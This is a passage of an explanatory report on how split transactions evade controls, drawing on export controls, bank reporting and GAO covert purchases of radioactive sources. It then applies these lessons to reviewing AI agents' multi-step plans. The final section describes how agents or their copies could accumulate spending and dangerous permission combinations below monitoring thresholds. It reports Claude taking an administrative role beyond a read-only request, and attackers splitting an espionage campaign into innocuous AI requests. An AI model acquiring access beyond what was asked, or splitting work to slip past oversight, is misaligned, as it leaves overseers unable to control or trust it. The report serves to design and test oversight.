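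Governments have shared approvals in narrower cases. In 1974 the Zangger Committee, another group of nuclear suppliers, agreed to exchange information each year on exports or licences to countries that had no nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Since 2008 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have told each other which specialised nuclear exports they approve for India. But both arrangements concern countries outside the treaty, so neither covered Iran or Libya, which had joined it.

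Under the group's guidelines, members should also be especially cautious about sensitive exports to a country with entities that "more than one" member has refused to supply, according to an amendment reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012). This is reasonable, but the second government may have refused mainly because of what the first one told it. In that case, two denial notices are weaker evidence than two independent judgments. Notices would be more useful if they included the basis for the decision.

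### The Iran procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It went further than sharing notices by creating a single route for legitimate purchases, with one body to review them all. Before 2003 Iran had obtained much of what its nuclear and missile work needed through front companies, universities and diplomatic channels, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*.

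The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains how the channel worked. An exporter applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the UN Security Council. Most goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists needed a proposal, even if the buyer was an ordinary factory. So did unlisted goods if the government decided they could contribute to activities the deal did not allow. The proposal named the goods, exporter, importer, final user and place of use, and included an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian authority. The exporting government also needed the right to check that use later.

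The Security Council passed the proposal to the working group, which consisted of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States, with the EU as coordinator. The group had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension, and could approve only by consensus. If it recommended refusal, two members could ask the deal's Joint Commission to review the case, which could take up to 15 more working days. The Council then had five working days to decide. The slowest route therefore took 50 working days, or ten weeks, not counting translation, while the average was 50 calendar days.

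This procedure was well suited to detecting splitting by part. If six countries had each proposed to sell one component to the same Iranian firm, the group would have received all six proposals, including any it had already approved. Each proposal also had to state the quantity, and a government might have to resubmit it if the quantity changed. But a smuggler would not have applied, so the channel could only help against smuggling by making undeclared purchases easier to recognise as illegal.

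The working group had little opportunity to look for such patterns, because it received few proposals and only five countries ever submitted any. Governments had submitted 16 by mid-June 2017 (Institute for Science and International Security, *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*). The total was 44 in December 2019 (Pecsteen de Buytswerve 2019, *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*) and 52 in June 2021. Three years later it was still 52, of which the Security Council had approved 37 and not approved five, and governments had withdrawn ten (Frazier 2024, *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator*).

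Iran blamed American sanctions. Its ambassador wrote in December 2020 that they had made the benefits of the deal "almost completely inaccessible" (Byrne Nason, 2021, *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator*). Sanctions very likely frightened off exporters and their banks, but they don't explain everything. The channel had received few proposals in its first 17 months, before the United States left the working group in May 2018, and some proposals arrived long after that departure. A seven-week wait and an unfamiliar procedure may also have discouraged small sales.

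Some of Iran's nuclear trade also did not need approval. Governments only had to notify the Security Council about certain equipment for light water reactors, the common type used in power stations. They sent 14 such notifications in the six months to June 2024 but no new proposals. So the low number of proposals doesn't mean Iran had stopped buying nuclear equipment, and it can't be used to estimate what Iran bought in secret.

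By May 2025 the working group had held 99 meetings, almost two for each proposal, and had nothing under review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). That August, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions, and the sanctions took effect again in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move, but even on their view the channel had ended by 18 October, when the resolution that established it was due to expire.

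### What banks can tell investigators and each other

US financial institutions send their reports on cash and suspicious activity to one FinCEN database. An investigator can find reports from several banks about the same person, but a bank cannot search its competitors' reports. If someone splits small deposits among several banks, the database will have no record of them unless at least one bank becomes suspicious and files a report. Even if every bank files one, an investigator has to notice that the reports are related.

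It is unclear how often investigators make such connections. FinCEN surveys law enforcement agencies about the database, but only 2 to 10 percent responded from 2018 to 2022, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). GAO also found no complete government-wide figures on the results of money laundering investigations. The Justice Department was developing a database that might have provided them, but in 2025 it closed the task force programme responsible for the work.

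Banks can also exchange information directly under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law. The scheme is voluntary, and it protects institutions that register from being sued for sharing information about suspected money laundering or terrorist activity, or for not telling the customer they did so. According to Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN Promotes Use of Section 314(b) Safe Harbor*, FinCEN has promoted the scheme as a way to unravel layered transactions, which disguise where money came from.

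Banks had been reluctant to use the scheme for suspected fraud because they were unsure whether the protection applied. In June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance saying that it does, according to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). A bank can share information while the activity is still going on, without first identifying the proceeds of the fraud. It can share personal details, attempted transactions, video footage and alerts from its monitoring software.

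The OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin from the federal regulator of national banks, points out that a bank can share information with another registered bank even if it has no reason to think that the other bank knows the customer. This may be the most useful part of the guidance for split transactions, because a bank that notices one part of a split deposit rarely knows where the other parts went. If it could contact only banks with a known connection to the customer, it would already need much of the information it was trying to find.

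The main limit is that someone has to be suspicious first. Banks are also not allowed to tell each other that they have filed a SAR, unless they are preparing a joint one. A second bank can therefore learn why the first was worried, but not whether it reported the customer.

| Way of pooling | What goes in | Who can see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial notices | Refused dual-use exports | Member governments | Orders that every government approves |
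| Iran procurement channel | Proposed sales | Working group and Security Council | Sales that nobody declares |
| FinCEN's database | Reports on large cash transactions and suspicious activity | Authorised investigators | Small transactions that no bank finds suspicious |
| Section 314(b) | Suspicions that a bank chooses to share | Registered institutions it contacts | Customers whom no bank suspects |

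Each supplier of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order for research, also sees only its own customers' orders. A US government framework issued in 2024 asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. In May 2025 an executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. The government's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a way for suppliers to share data to identify customers who might be fraudulent or malicious.

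### Who stands behind a firm

A reviewer can connect transactions in pooled records only if they can tell which names are linked. For companies, this means knowing the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm.

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal record of such owners, and FinCEN began collecting the information in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule exempting all US companies and US owners. The exemption covered about 99 percent of the businesses previously required to report, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* (2026), which summarises a GAO report.

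In August 2026, the Treasury made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information that US owners had already supplied (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The final rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. Someone who wants to keep their ownership unreported can therefore form a US company instead.

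Treasury Secretary Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without harming national security. FinCEN had estimated that the law would cost small businesses nearly $30 billion and take more than 150 million hours of their time in its first two years, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*). That is about $920 and just under five hours for each of the estimated 32.6 million businesses affected.

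The benefit is harder to estimate because the record was never in full use. FinCEN gave six law enforcement agencies access in a pilot programme. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024, before the first exemption, and generally stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN attributed the low use to lawsuits and changes to the programme as well as to the exemption. Since the record was incomplete and few agencies could search it, low use is weak evidence that a complete record would have been useless. But nobody has published a count of the cases it helped to solve.

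On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every company that Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). New York's attorney general said the record was useful in criminal investigations and tax enforcement, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York joins lawsuit challenging federal company ownership disclosure rollback* (2026). In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general from other states had asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the law itself, arguing that regulating companies is a matter for the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

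The deletion is the most urgent issue because, if the states win, the court can restore the duty to report but may not be able to restore records that FinCEN has destroyed, in which case millions of owners would have to file again. The states say the deletion would also break federal record-keeping rules, and have asked the court to stop it while the case continues. As Sidley noted, it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting records. US companies remain exempt for now.

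### Privacy, trade secrets and mistaken matches

A pooled record contains information about many people who have done nothing wrong, and a leak or an improper search can expose all of them. Deleting data that nobody needs is a reasonable safeguard, and the designer can also limit what each user sees. A pharmacy assistant using the pseudoephedrine log only needs to know whether to refuse the sale, not where else the customer has shopped. Section 314(b) protects privacy by requiring a suspicion before information is shared, but this misses customers whom nobody suspects. A regulator who wants to catch those customers has to record innocent transactions too, and should restrict who can search them and for how long.

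Companies worry that pooling will reveal their customers and products to competitors. In the Iran channel, a proposal went to several governments whose own firms might have wanted the same contract. The members agreed in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* to prevent unauthorised disclosure, with physical security where appropriate. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the reviewing governments still learn about the sale. Sending approvals to the IAEA, as Albright and Hinderstein suggested, would partly avoid this because the agency doesn't compete for sales.

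False matches become more common as the pool grows. If an unrelated person has a probability p of matching a suspect's details, a search of N people will produce about N × p false matches. With p at 1 in 100,000, a bank searching 100,000 customers would expect one false match, while a search of 50 million people across many banks would produce about 500. Requiring a second, independent detail that matches only one unrelated person in 1,000 would reduce the 500 to about one every two searches. Addresses and telephone numbers would remove fewer false matches than this, because relatives share both.

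A mistake can also do more damage once several reviewers share it. If one bank wrongly suspects a customer, the customer may have trouble at other banks too. The banks need not tell the customer what they have shared, so the customer may never learn what to correct. A reviewer should therefore treat a match as a reason to ask questions and look for its own evidence. If the suspicion proves wrong, the bank that raised it should send a correction to every institution it warned.

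## Testing a check with covert purchases

Pooled records help reviewers connect split transactions, but reviewers can't tell from them how many they still miss. Investigators can find out with a covert test, in which they pose as customers and try to get a divided purchase past the check. Researchers studying the limits on cold medicine had to infer the rules' effect from counts of drug labs, but investigators running a covert test know what each buyer intends and therefore which orders the check should have stopped.

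GAO has tested US controls on radioactive sources this way three times and published the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022. These sources are small sealed capsules of radioactive material, which hospitals use to treat cancer and industry uses to find flaws in welds. The fear is that someone will use the material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

### Five categories, with a threshold at category 2

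The IAEA ranks quantities of radioactive material in five categories of danger. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) explains that the ranking starts from the smallest amount of a material that could permanently injure someone who handled it.

| Category | Quantity, as a multiple of the smallest injurious amount | Does the US track it and require sellers to verify the licence with a regulator? |
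|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Yes |
| 2 | 10 to just under 1,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to just under 10 | No |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 (permanent injury unlikely) | No |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers, or leaves this to states that have agreed to run compatible programmes. Since 2009 a national system has tracked radioactive sources in categories 1 and 2. Before selling a source in either category, a vendor must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online service. For category 3, the vendor may instead obtain a copy of the licence.

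A buyer can defeat this threshold check by splitting by amount. Two sources that each contain six times the injurious amount belong to category 3, but together they contain twelve times that amount, which is category 2. A licence limits how much its holder may possess, but the tracking system doesn't record category 3 sales, so it cannot compare a buyer's total with that limit.

### The three tests

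*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the first test. GAO's investigators created two companies that existed only on paper, then applied to the NRC for one licence and to a state for another. The NRC granted its licence in about four weeks without visiting. The state's examiner wanted to see the office first, so GAO withdrew that application.

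The investigators altered the NRC licence to raise the permitted quantity, and two suppliers agreed to ship them equipment containing radioactive material. The real licence covered a category 4 quantity (Woodward, 2017, *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*), but the equipment from both suppliers would have added up to category 3. The investigators thought that orders from more suppliers might have reached category 2. They did not buy the equipment, partly because they had nowhere safe to store it. The NRC suspended licensing and then began to require a site visit or an office meeting for new applicants (Government Executive, *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials*).

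GAO ran a second test to see whether those changes had worked. It set up three companies, rented an empty building for each, and applied to one NRC office and two states for a licence for a category 3 source just below the category 2 threshold. Two of the regulators refused after visiting the sites. An official at the third accepted the company's assurances and issued a licence, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). GAO used this licence and an altered copy to place orders with two vendors, and both agreed to sell, though GAO stopped before buying anything. The two sources together would have been a category 2 quantity, but each order was in category 3, so neither vendor had to check with the regulator.

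For the 2022 report, the investigators sent vendors forged licences instead of applying for real ones, and two US vendors each sold and shipped a category 3 quantity. An investigator inspected each package on arrival and refused to accept it, so the material never left the control of the vendor or the shipper. GAO concluded that a buyer might be able to accumulate a category 2 quantity by repeating such purchases.

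A third order failed because the vendor, a foreign company, asked the state regulator about the licence. The regulator realised the licence was fraudulent and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. No US rule had required the vendor to ask, and asking was against its financial interest. The two vendors that sold the material had followed all of the NRC's requirements, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Better compliance would therefore not have prevented those sales.

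### Why the third regulator said yes

GAO sent similar applications to three regulators in 2015, so the NRC could compare one failure with two successes. All three regulators used essentially the same guidance for their visits, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. White, a health physicist at the NRC, wrote that the official in the state that granted the licence had not completed all the required steps. This suggested that the problem was the failure to follow the guidance, not the guidance itself, so the NRC and the states retrained their licensing and inspection staff.

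The two refusals are only limited evidence that the visits work. GAO had left the buildings empty and had not tried to make them look like working businesses, so it is not surprising that the regulators found inadequate safety facilities and incomplete applications. The same visits might not have exposed a better-prepared applicant. The approval is strong evidence of a failure, because that building was empty too.

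The test also found a weakness that retraining could not correct. A vendor could have accepted an altered licence for a category 3 source without asking anyone whether it was genuine, even if every licensing official had followed every step.

### The regulator's reply

The NRC's defence begins with the lower risk of category 3 sources. According to its *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, prolonged contact with them can cause permanent injury but is unlikely to cause death. The NRC therefore thought it reasonable to reserve the strictest controls for categories 1 and 2, which account for about 11,000 transfers a year. It had also considered replacing some 20,000 paper licences but found this would be impractical and too expensive.

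GAO found in 2019 that a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths from the evacuation and cost billions of dollars. An accident at the University of Washington that year cost $156 million, although it involved less than a category 3 quantity. When the NRC sets security requirements, it considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which leaves out the main damage a dirty bomb would be likely to do.

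The NRC replied that GAO had considered the consequences of an attack but not its likelihood. The objection is fair, because even a terrible outcome may be too improbable to justify an expensive rule. But deciding whether it is requires estimating the probability, and the absence of known attacks is not enough to do that.

The NRC also said that its controls on categories 1 and 2 were effective and that GAO agreed. GAO explained that it had not tried to buy those quantities because vendors must verify the licences. None of the three tests challenged these controls directly, so the tests do not show that they work. In 2015 investigators obtained commitments for a category 2 quantity without encountering the category 2 controls. Strong controls above the threshold matter much less if a buyer can reach a controlled quantity through uncontrolled orders.

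### A proposed rule and a tied vote

The NRC went further on site visits than on sales. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require an in-person visit, including questions about security, to every unknown applicant, including those seeking category 3 quantities. GAO eventually accepted this as sufficient and closed the related recommendation.

In December 2021 the commissioners told their staff to draft a rule on sales of category 3 sources, but decided not to add them to the tracking system. A proposal to extend the system had failed in 2009 on a two-to-two vote. Under the draft, as set out in *Proposed Rule* (Dorman, 2022), a vendor would have had to verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or online within the seven days before the transfer. Applicants would also have had to show that they would use the material as stated, for example by installing safety and security equipment.

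This would have made forged and altered licences much less useful. It would have done less to prevent splitting, because the national system still wouldn't have kept a running total of category 3 purchases. That is why GAO had asked for both verification and tracking in 2016.

The staff estimated the net cost at $23.1 million. They recommended the rule anyway because it would keep people without valid licences from obtaining category 3 quantities, a benefit they did not express in money. Crowell agreed in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* that the rule addressed existing vulnerabilities, and the NRC's chair, Christopher Hanson, also voted for it.

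The other two commissioners rejected the main provisions. Caputo, in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, objected that the rule would burden more than 4,000 licensees without any measured benefit. Caputo called GAO's findings "isolated instances" and noted that licensees had reported only one event involving a category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. Wright (2024), in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, saw no evidence of a threat, vulnerability or consequence that would justify the measures.

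The cost is less than $5,800 per licensee. If an attack with purchased sources would cost $1 billion, the rule would pay for itself by reducing the chance of such an attack by 2.3 percentage points over the period the estimate covers. At $5 billion, a reduction of about half a percentage point would be enough. Caputo and Wright may have been right that the true reduction would be smaller, but neither estimated it.

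The count of reported events is also weak evidence that nobody is exploiting the gap. A vendor that accepts a forged licence believes it has made an ordinary sale and has nothing to report. GAO photographed the first of its two deliveries in November 2021, but the NRC did not learn of the investigation until March 2022. Even a perfect count could be zero by chance. If someone tried to buy material for an attack once every ten years on average, there would be about an even chance of no attempts in a seven-year period.

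The commissioners tied, so the rule failed on 8 March 2024, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024). The NRC formally abandoned it on 2 April, according to the Federal Register (2024). In March 2026, the NRC told GAO that it was still discussing the problem with licensees and states but had not changed its position. GAO noted that the NRC had also postponed work on security features that would make licences harder to forge, and now expects to finish that work between January and March 2027.

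Nothing published since then suggests a change on category 3. GAO (2026) reported in June that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations GAO prioritized in May 2025. The security of radioactive sources was one of three areas GAO singled out for prompt attention.

Meanwhile, the NRC has proposed to relax some of its requirements for categories 1 and 2, following a presidential order to revise all its regulations. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026), holders of category 2 material would no longer have to check every week that it is still there, or run a separate programme to maintain and test their alarms. The NRC reasons that ordinary use of the material and the alarms would reveal most problems. That is plausible for equipment in daily use, but an alarm that rarely sounds can be broken for a long time before anyone notices. The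 NRC plans to publish the final version on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable (2026).

### What a few purchases can establish

A single successful purchase proves that a gap exists. GAO used only publicly available information and technologies for its 2022 report, which makes it harder to argue that only an insider could have done the same.

But three tests cannot establish how often the check fails. Suppose each attempt has the same independent probability p of getting through. The chance that n attempts reveal at least one failure is

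1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the check fails 20 percent of the time, three attempts have a 49 percent chance of revealing a failure, and ten have an 89 percent chance. In its second test, GAO got one approval from three applications, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate is below 5 percent, a tester would need 59 attempts in a row without a failure. The tester would also have to choose reviewers or vendors at random, which GAO did not do.

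A covert test also cannot measure how often criminals use the gap. Even if every vendor accepted forged licences, there might be no buyers who wanted material for a bomb. Some people do want radioactive material for an attack. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, intended to release the material at a shopping mall. But he already had access to the devices, so checking buyers' licences would not have stopped him. To estimate how often criminals use the gap, a regulator would need other evidence, such as an audit that compares a sample of past sales with its own copies of the licences.

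### Designing a test

To test for splitting, a reviewer has to attempt the whole purchase. If GAO had placed only one category 3 order in 2015, it could have learned that the vendor accepted an altered licence, but not that a buyer could reach category 2. The reviewer should define a total or combination that the check is supposed to prevent, then try to obtain it in parts that each look acceptable. A check that withstands splitting by amount may still fail when several people or firms place the orders, so each method of splitting needs its own test.

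The tester should also send the same request to several reviewers and record why each one refused. A refusal over a missing form is weaker evidence that the check catches splitting than a refusal because the reviewer noticed a second order. If a reviewer refuses for a reason unrelated to splitting, the tester can fix the request and try again.

Taking a covert purchase further gives stronger evidence but is less safe. In the first two tests GAO stopped once vendors had committed to sell, so a vendor might still have discovered the problem before shipping. Its later purchases removed that doubt, but they required a shipper that GAO had vetted and a plan to return the material. GAO also wanted to test customs checks on imported sources but could not, because some foreign vendors would not use the vetted shipper and others referred it to their US subsidiaries, whose goods would never have crossed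 the border. Where a real delivery would be too dangerous, a tester can substitute something harmless that the reviewer cannot distinguish from the real thing.

Publishing the results puts pressure on the regulator but may also help an evader. GAO published its findings in 2022 but kept sensitive details of its method in a restricted version. Testers can usually do the same, since the public needs to know that a gap exists but not how to exploit it.

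After a regulator changes a check, someone should retest the part that changed. For its 2022 report, GAO bypassed the licensing offices, so its results don't show whether the 2019 guidance improved site visits. GAO also cannot make the NRC act on its findings, and vendors may still sell category 3 sources without verifying the licence with a regulator. Whoever commissions a covert test should therefore decide beforehand who must correct any failure and by when.

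## Reviewing an AI system's plan when it arrives in steps

Before an AI system starts a long task, it can write out a plan for people or other AI systems to examine. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed organising advanced AI around this kind of review, in what he calls an "open agency". Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out as separate tasks with budgets and deadlines. Any of these systems can be highly capable. Drexler expects safety to come from separating the roles and from putting plans in writing, where others can read and reject them.

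*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a simple version of this with 248 people. An AI assistant drew up step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in the planning and the execution. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes, but it did not help them judge when to trust the result, perhaps because wrong plans could look convincing. It also took a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks it made the plan worse. The tasks were familiar, so a plan with hundreds of technical steps would probably be even harder to judge.

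Showing a reviewer an AI system's plan one step at a time makes each step easier to understand, but it puts the reviewer in the position of a bank that looks at each deposit separately.

### A plan of 200 steps

Suppose a company asks an AI system to open a new warehouse. The system proposes 200 steps, such as renting a building, buying shelves and connecting the site to the company's payment system. A manager reviews any step that costs $10,000 or more. Every step costs less than that, so the manager reviews none of them, even though the total could come close to $2 million.

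If the plan's 200 steps cost $6,500 on average, the whole plan costs $1.3 million. A company with a budget of $600,000 could keep a running total and stop the work before step 93, which would exceed the budget. But by then it would have spent $598,000 on a warehouse it could not afford to finish, so it would do better to add up the whole plan before step 1.

This total avoids two weaknesses of the daily total for cash, because it never restarts and the reviewer knows that all 200 steps belong together. The problem of identity remains, because an AI system can hand parts of a task to copies of itself. If each of ten copies has its own limit of $600,000, together they can spend $6 million. The limit should therefore apply to the person or department the work is for, and all copies should share it, much as a bank totals the deposits that several people make for one beneficiary.

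The company can count computing power in the same way, as the EU's AI Act does when it adds up the computation from every stage of a model's training. Permissions don't add up like money. Ten permissions to read the same folder are no worse than one, but two different permissions may be dangerous together, so the reviewer needs a current list of everything the system can read, change or control.

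Letting permissions expire also helps. Suppose the plan takes 100 days and 40 of its steps each need a different permission for two days. If each permission ends with its step, the system will hold fewer than one at a time on average. If none expires, it will finish with all 40, which can be combined in 780 pairs. Expiry cannot undo what the system has already done with a permission, such as copying a customer file, so the list should include what the system has kept as well as what it may still do.

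### Looking for dangerous combinations

Three steps in the warehouse plan concern payments. Step 31 lets the system add new suppliers to the payment system, so that contractors get paid promptly. Step 88 lets it approve invoices, because a backlog is delaying deliveries. Step 140 removes the second signature on payments under $10,000, for the same reason. Each step has a sensible explanation, but together they let the system make payments under $10,000 to anyone without a person's consent. The running total would eventually limit the loss, but it would not show that the system had this power.

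A reviewer who looked for such combinations directly would have 19,900 pairs of steps to check, and 1,313,400 groups of three. At one minute each, the pairs would take about 332 hours and the groups of three more than ten working years. There are also nearly 65 million groups of four. A computer could check them much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one group of three in every 1,000, someone would have to deal with about 1,300 false alarms for this plan alone.

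Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that checking the parts of a system separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. The proof needs only two capabilities that are harmless separately and a rule that together they produce a forbidden result. Separate checks fail only when a forbidden result requires more than one capability.

Such dependencies are common in ordinary AI work. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several software tools and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed two or more capabilities together. Most of these combinations are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often plans are dangerous. But they seem too common for a reviewer to treat as exceptions.

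Spera also describes a way to avoid checking every group. The reviewer writes rules about which capabilities produce which others, and a program applies them to everything the plan provides. The program counts the unmet conditions for each rule and lowers the count whenever one is met. When the count reaches zero, it adds the rule's result to the list of capabilities, where that result may meet the conditions of other rules.

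In the warehouse plan, one rule might be that adding suppliers and approving invoices together give the power to pay a new supplier. Another might be that this power, without a second signature, gives the power to pay anyone unsupervised. The program would reach that result by applying the first rule and then the second. Even with 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules of three conditions each, this would take only a few thousand small operations. The company can run the program again after each approval to check whether adding the next step would produce a forbidden result.

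But the program finds only what its rules describe. If nobody has written the rule about second signatures, the program will pass the plan. In this way, a set of rules works like a control list that covers combinations as well as single items.

A reviewer can depend less on such rules by directly testing what the system can do. The company might list 20 outcomes it will not accept, such as the system making a payment that no person has approved or switching off the records of its actions. After each step, the reviewer checks whether the system can now cause any of them. For a plan of 200 steps, that makes 4,000 checks, compared with 1.3 million possible groups of three steps. The reviewer can often check by trial, for instance by having the system attempt an unapproved payment in a test copy of the payment system. If the payment goes through, the plan has a problem, even if nobody knows which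 steps caused it.

### Stating the purpose of each step

A bank usually has to guess why a customer split a deposit, but a company can require its AI system to state the purpose of every step in advance. The system should also list which later steps depend on that step and what money and access the step needs. The reviewer can then check whether the request fits the purpose, as the manufacturer of hydraulic cylinders did when it worked out how many the quarry could use.

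*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a mismatch of this kind in the company's own work. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected that the role went far beyond the request. Someone who saw only the role might have thought it reasonable, since administrators need such roles.

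The same comparison would help with the warehouse. Step 31 is supposed to get contractors paid promptly, which requires the system to add only perhaps a dozen named contractors. If the reviewer grants only that, the system will never be able to pay any supplier it chooses, whatever happens at steps 88 and 140. The reviewer prevents a dangerous combination without having to think of it. The main reason to favour review by purpose is that it does this with 200 questions for 200 steps, each about only one step.

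The stated purpose may still be wrong or misleading. The planner writes both the step and its explanation, so a good explanation is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent source. Participants in He and colleagues' study had similar trouble with plausible plans. The reviewer should check the purpose against what happens later. If the system said it needed step 31 to pay contractors and has paid none three weeks later, the reviewer should ask what the permission is for and withdraw it in the meantime.

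A purpose can also be too broad to be useful. Almost any step would fit "open the warehouse", just as almost any metal part would fit "the oil and gas industry". A reviewer can ask what the plan would lose without the step, and can refuse a risky step if the plan would lose nothing or only a little time.

Comparing several competing plans, as Drexler suggests, would make this easier. If three of four plans for opening the warehouse leave the rules on second signatures unchanged, the reviewer has good reason to ask why the fourth changes them. Export officers can rarely make such a comparison, because a buyer presents only the order it wants to place. The comparison is less useful if all four plans come from the same AI model, because they may all include the same unnecessary change.

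### Refusing a step that breaks no rule

The equivalent of a catch-all control is a reviewer who may refuse a step even when it is under every limit, is not on any list of dangers and does not complete any combination that the rules forbid.

Sending the same code can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so Anthropic's automated check determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted before Claude sends it. An export officer similarly considers who the buyer is when a quarry and a missile programme order identical cylinders.

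The reviewer also needs to know how much doubt justifies a refusal. For an AI system's plan, suspicion should usually be enough, because a refusal does far less harm than the seizure of a shop owner's bank account. When a reviewer refuses a step, the system can explain it better or propose another. The people who wanted the warehouse lose some time, but they can appeal to someone with more authority.

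But many small delays can make the system hardly worth using. If the reviewer stops 10 percent of harmless steps and each stop takes half an hour to clear up, a plan of 200 harmless steps will be delayed by about ten hours. At 1 percent, the delay is one hour. The stricter standard may be worthwhile for irreversible steps, such as deleting records or sending money abroad, while the looser one is enough for a draft that someone will read anyway.

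Past refusals can also help determine when a person should review a system's actions. In Anthropic's system, when an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a person to approve each action. This threshold has the usual weakness that a system with 19 scattered blocks stays below it. Still, repeated attempts bring in a human reviewer, whereas a buyer turned down by one supplier can often try the next without anyone noticing.

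### Keeping one record of all approvals

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group mostly do not tell one another which exports they have approved. A company would make the same mistake if its finance department approved step 31 of an AI system's plan, its operations manager step 88 and its auditors step 140, and each kept a separate file. All three need a shared record of what the others have approved. That record should also cover other plans that the same AI system or its copies are carrying out, since one plan might provide a permission that another uses.

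The record of each approval should state what the reviewer checked. Otherwise the operations manager may assume that the finance department considered the risk of fraud, when it checked only that step 31 was affordable.

Such a record is far easier to keep than a register of world trade. Computers already carry out most of an AI system's steps, so they can easily record each one, including those below the spending limit. The records may contain personal data and business secrets, but the company can restrict who searches them. It should also store them where the AI system cannot alter them.

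Companies that offer AI systems to the public have a harder task, because they often see requests without the plan behind them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split an espionage operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer of dual-use goods in Russia whose requests each seemed ordinary. OpenAI now looks for patterns of behaviour across requests, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). But some users turn to several companies' models, according to OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title, so one company's records may show only part of what they are doing.

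### Planting test plans

A company can test how well its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting one among the real ones, as GAO did with its orders for radioactive material. Anthropic ran such a test before it changed how Claude Code, its programming tool, asks for permission. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

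The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated check blocked it in 937, or 89 percent.

| Who caught the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have caught only six more commands and still missed 110. The result warrants some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in interrupting users less. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than on a real project. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would miss more than half.

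The decline in refusals over a session matters most for a long plan. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In a plan of 200 steps, three-quarters of the requests come after the fiftieth. If the rate fell from 17 to 5 percent after the fiftieth request, and a dangerous step were equally likely to be anywhere in the plan, a person would catch it about 8 percent of the time. Dividing a plan into more steps to make each one easier to judge could therefore make the review worse.

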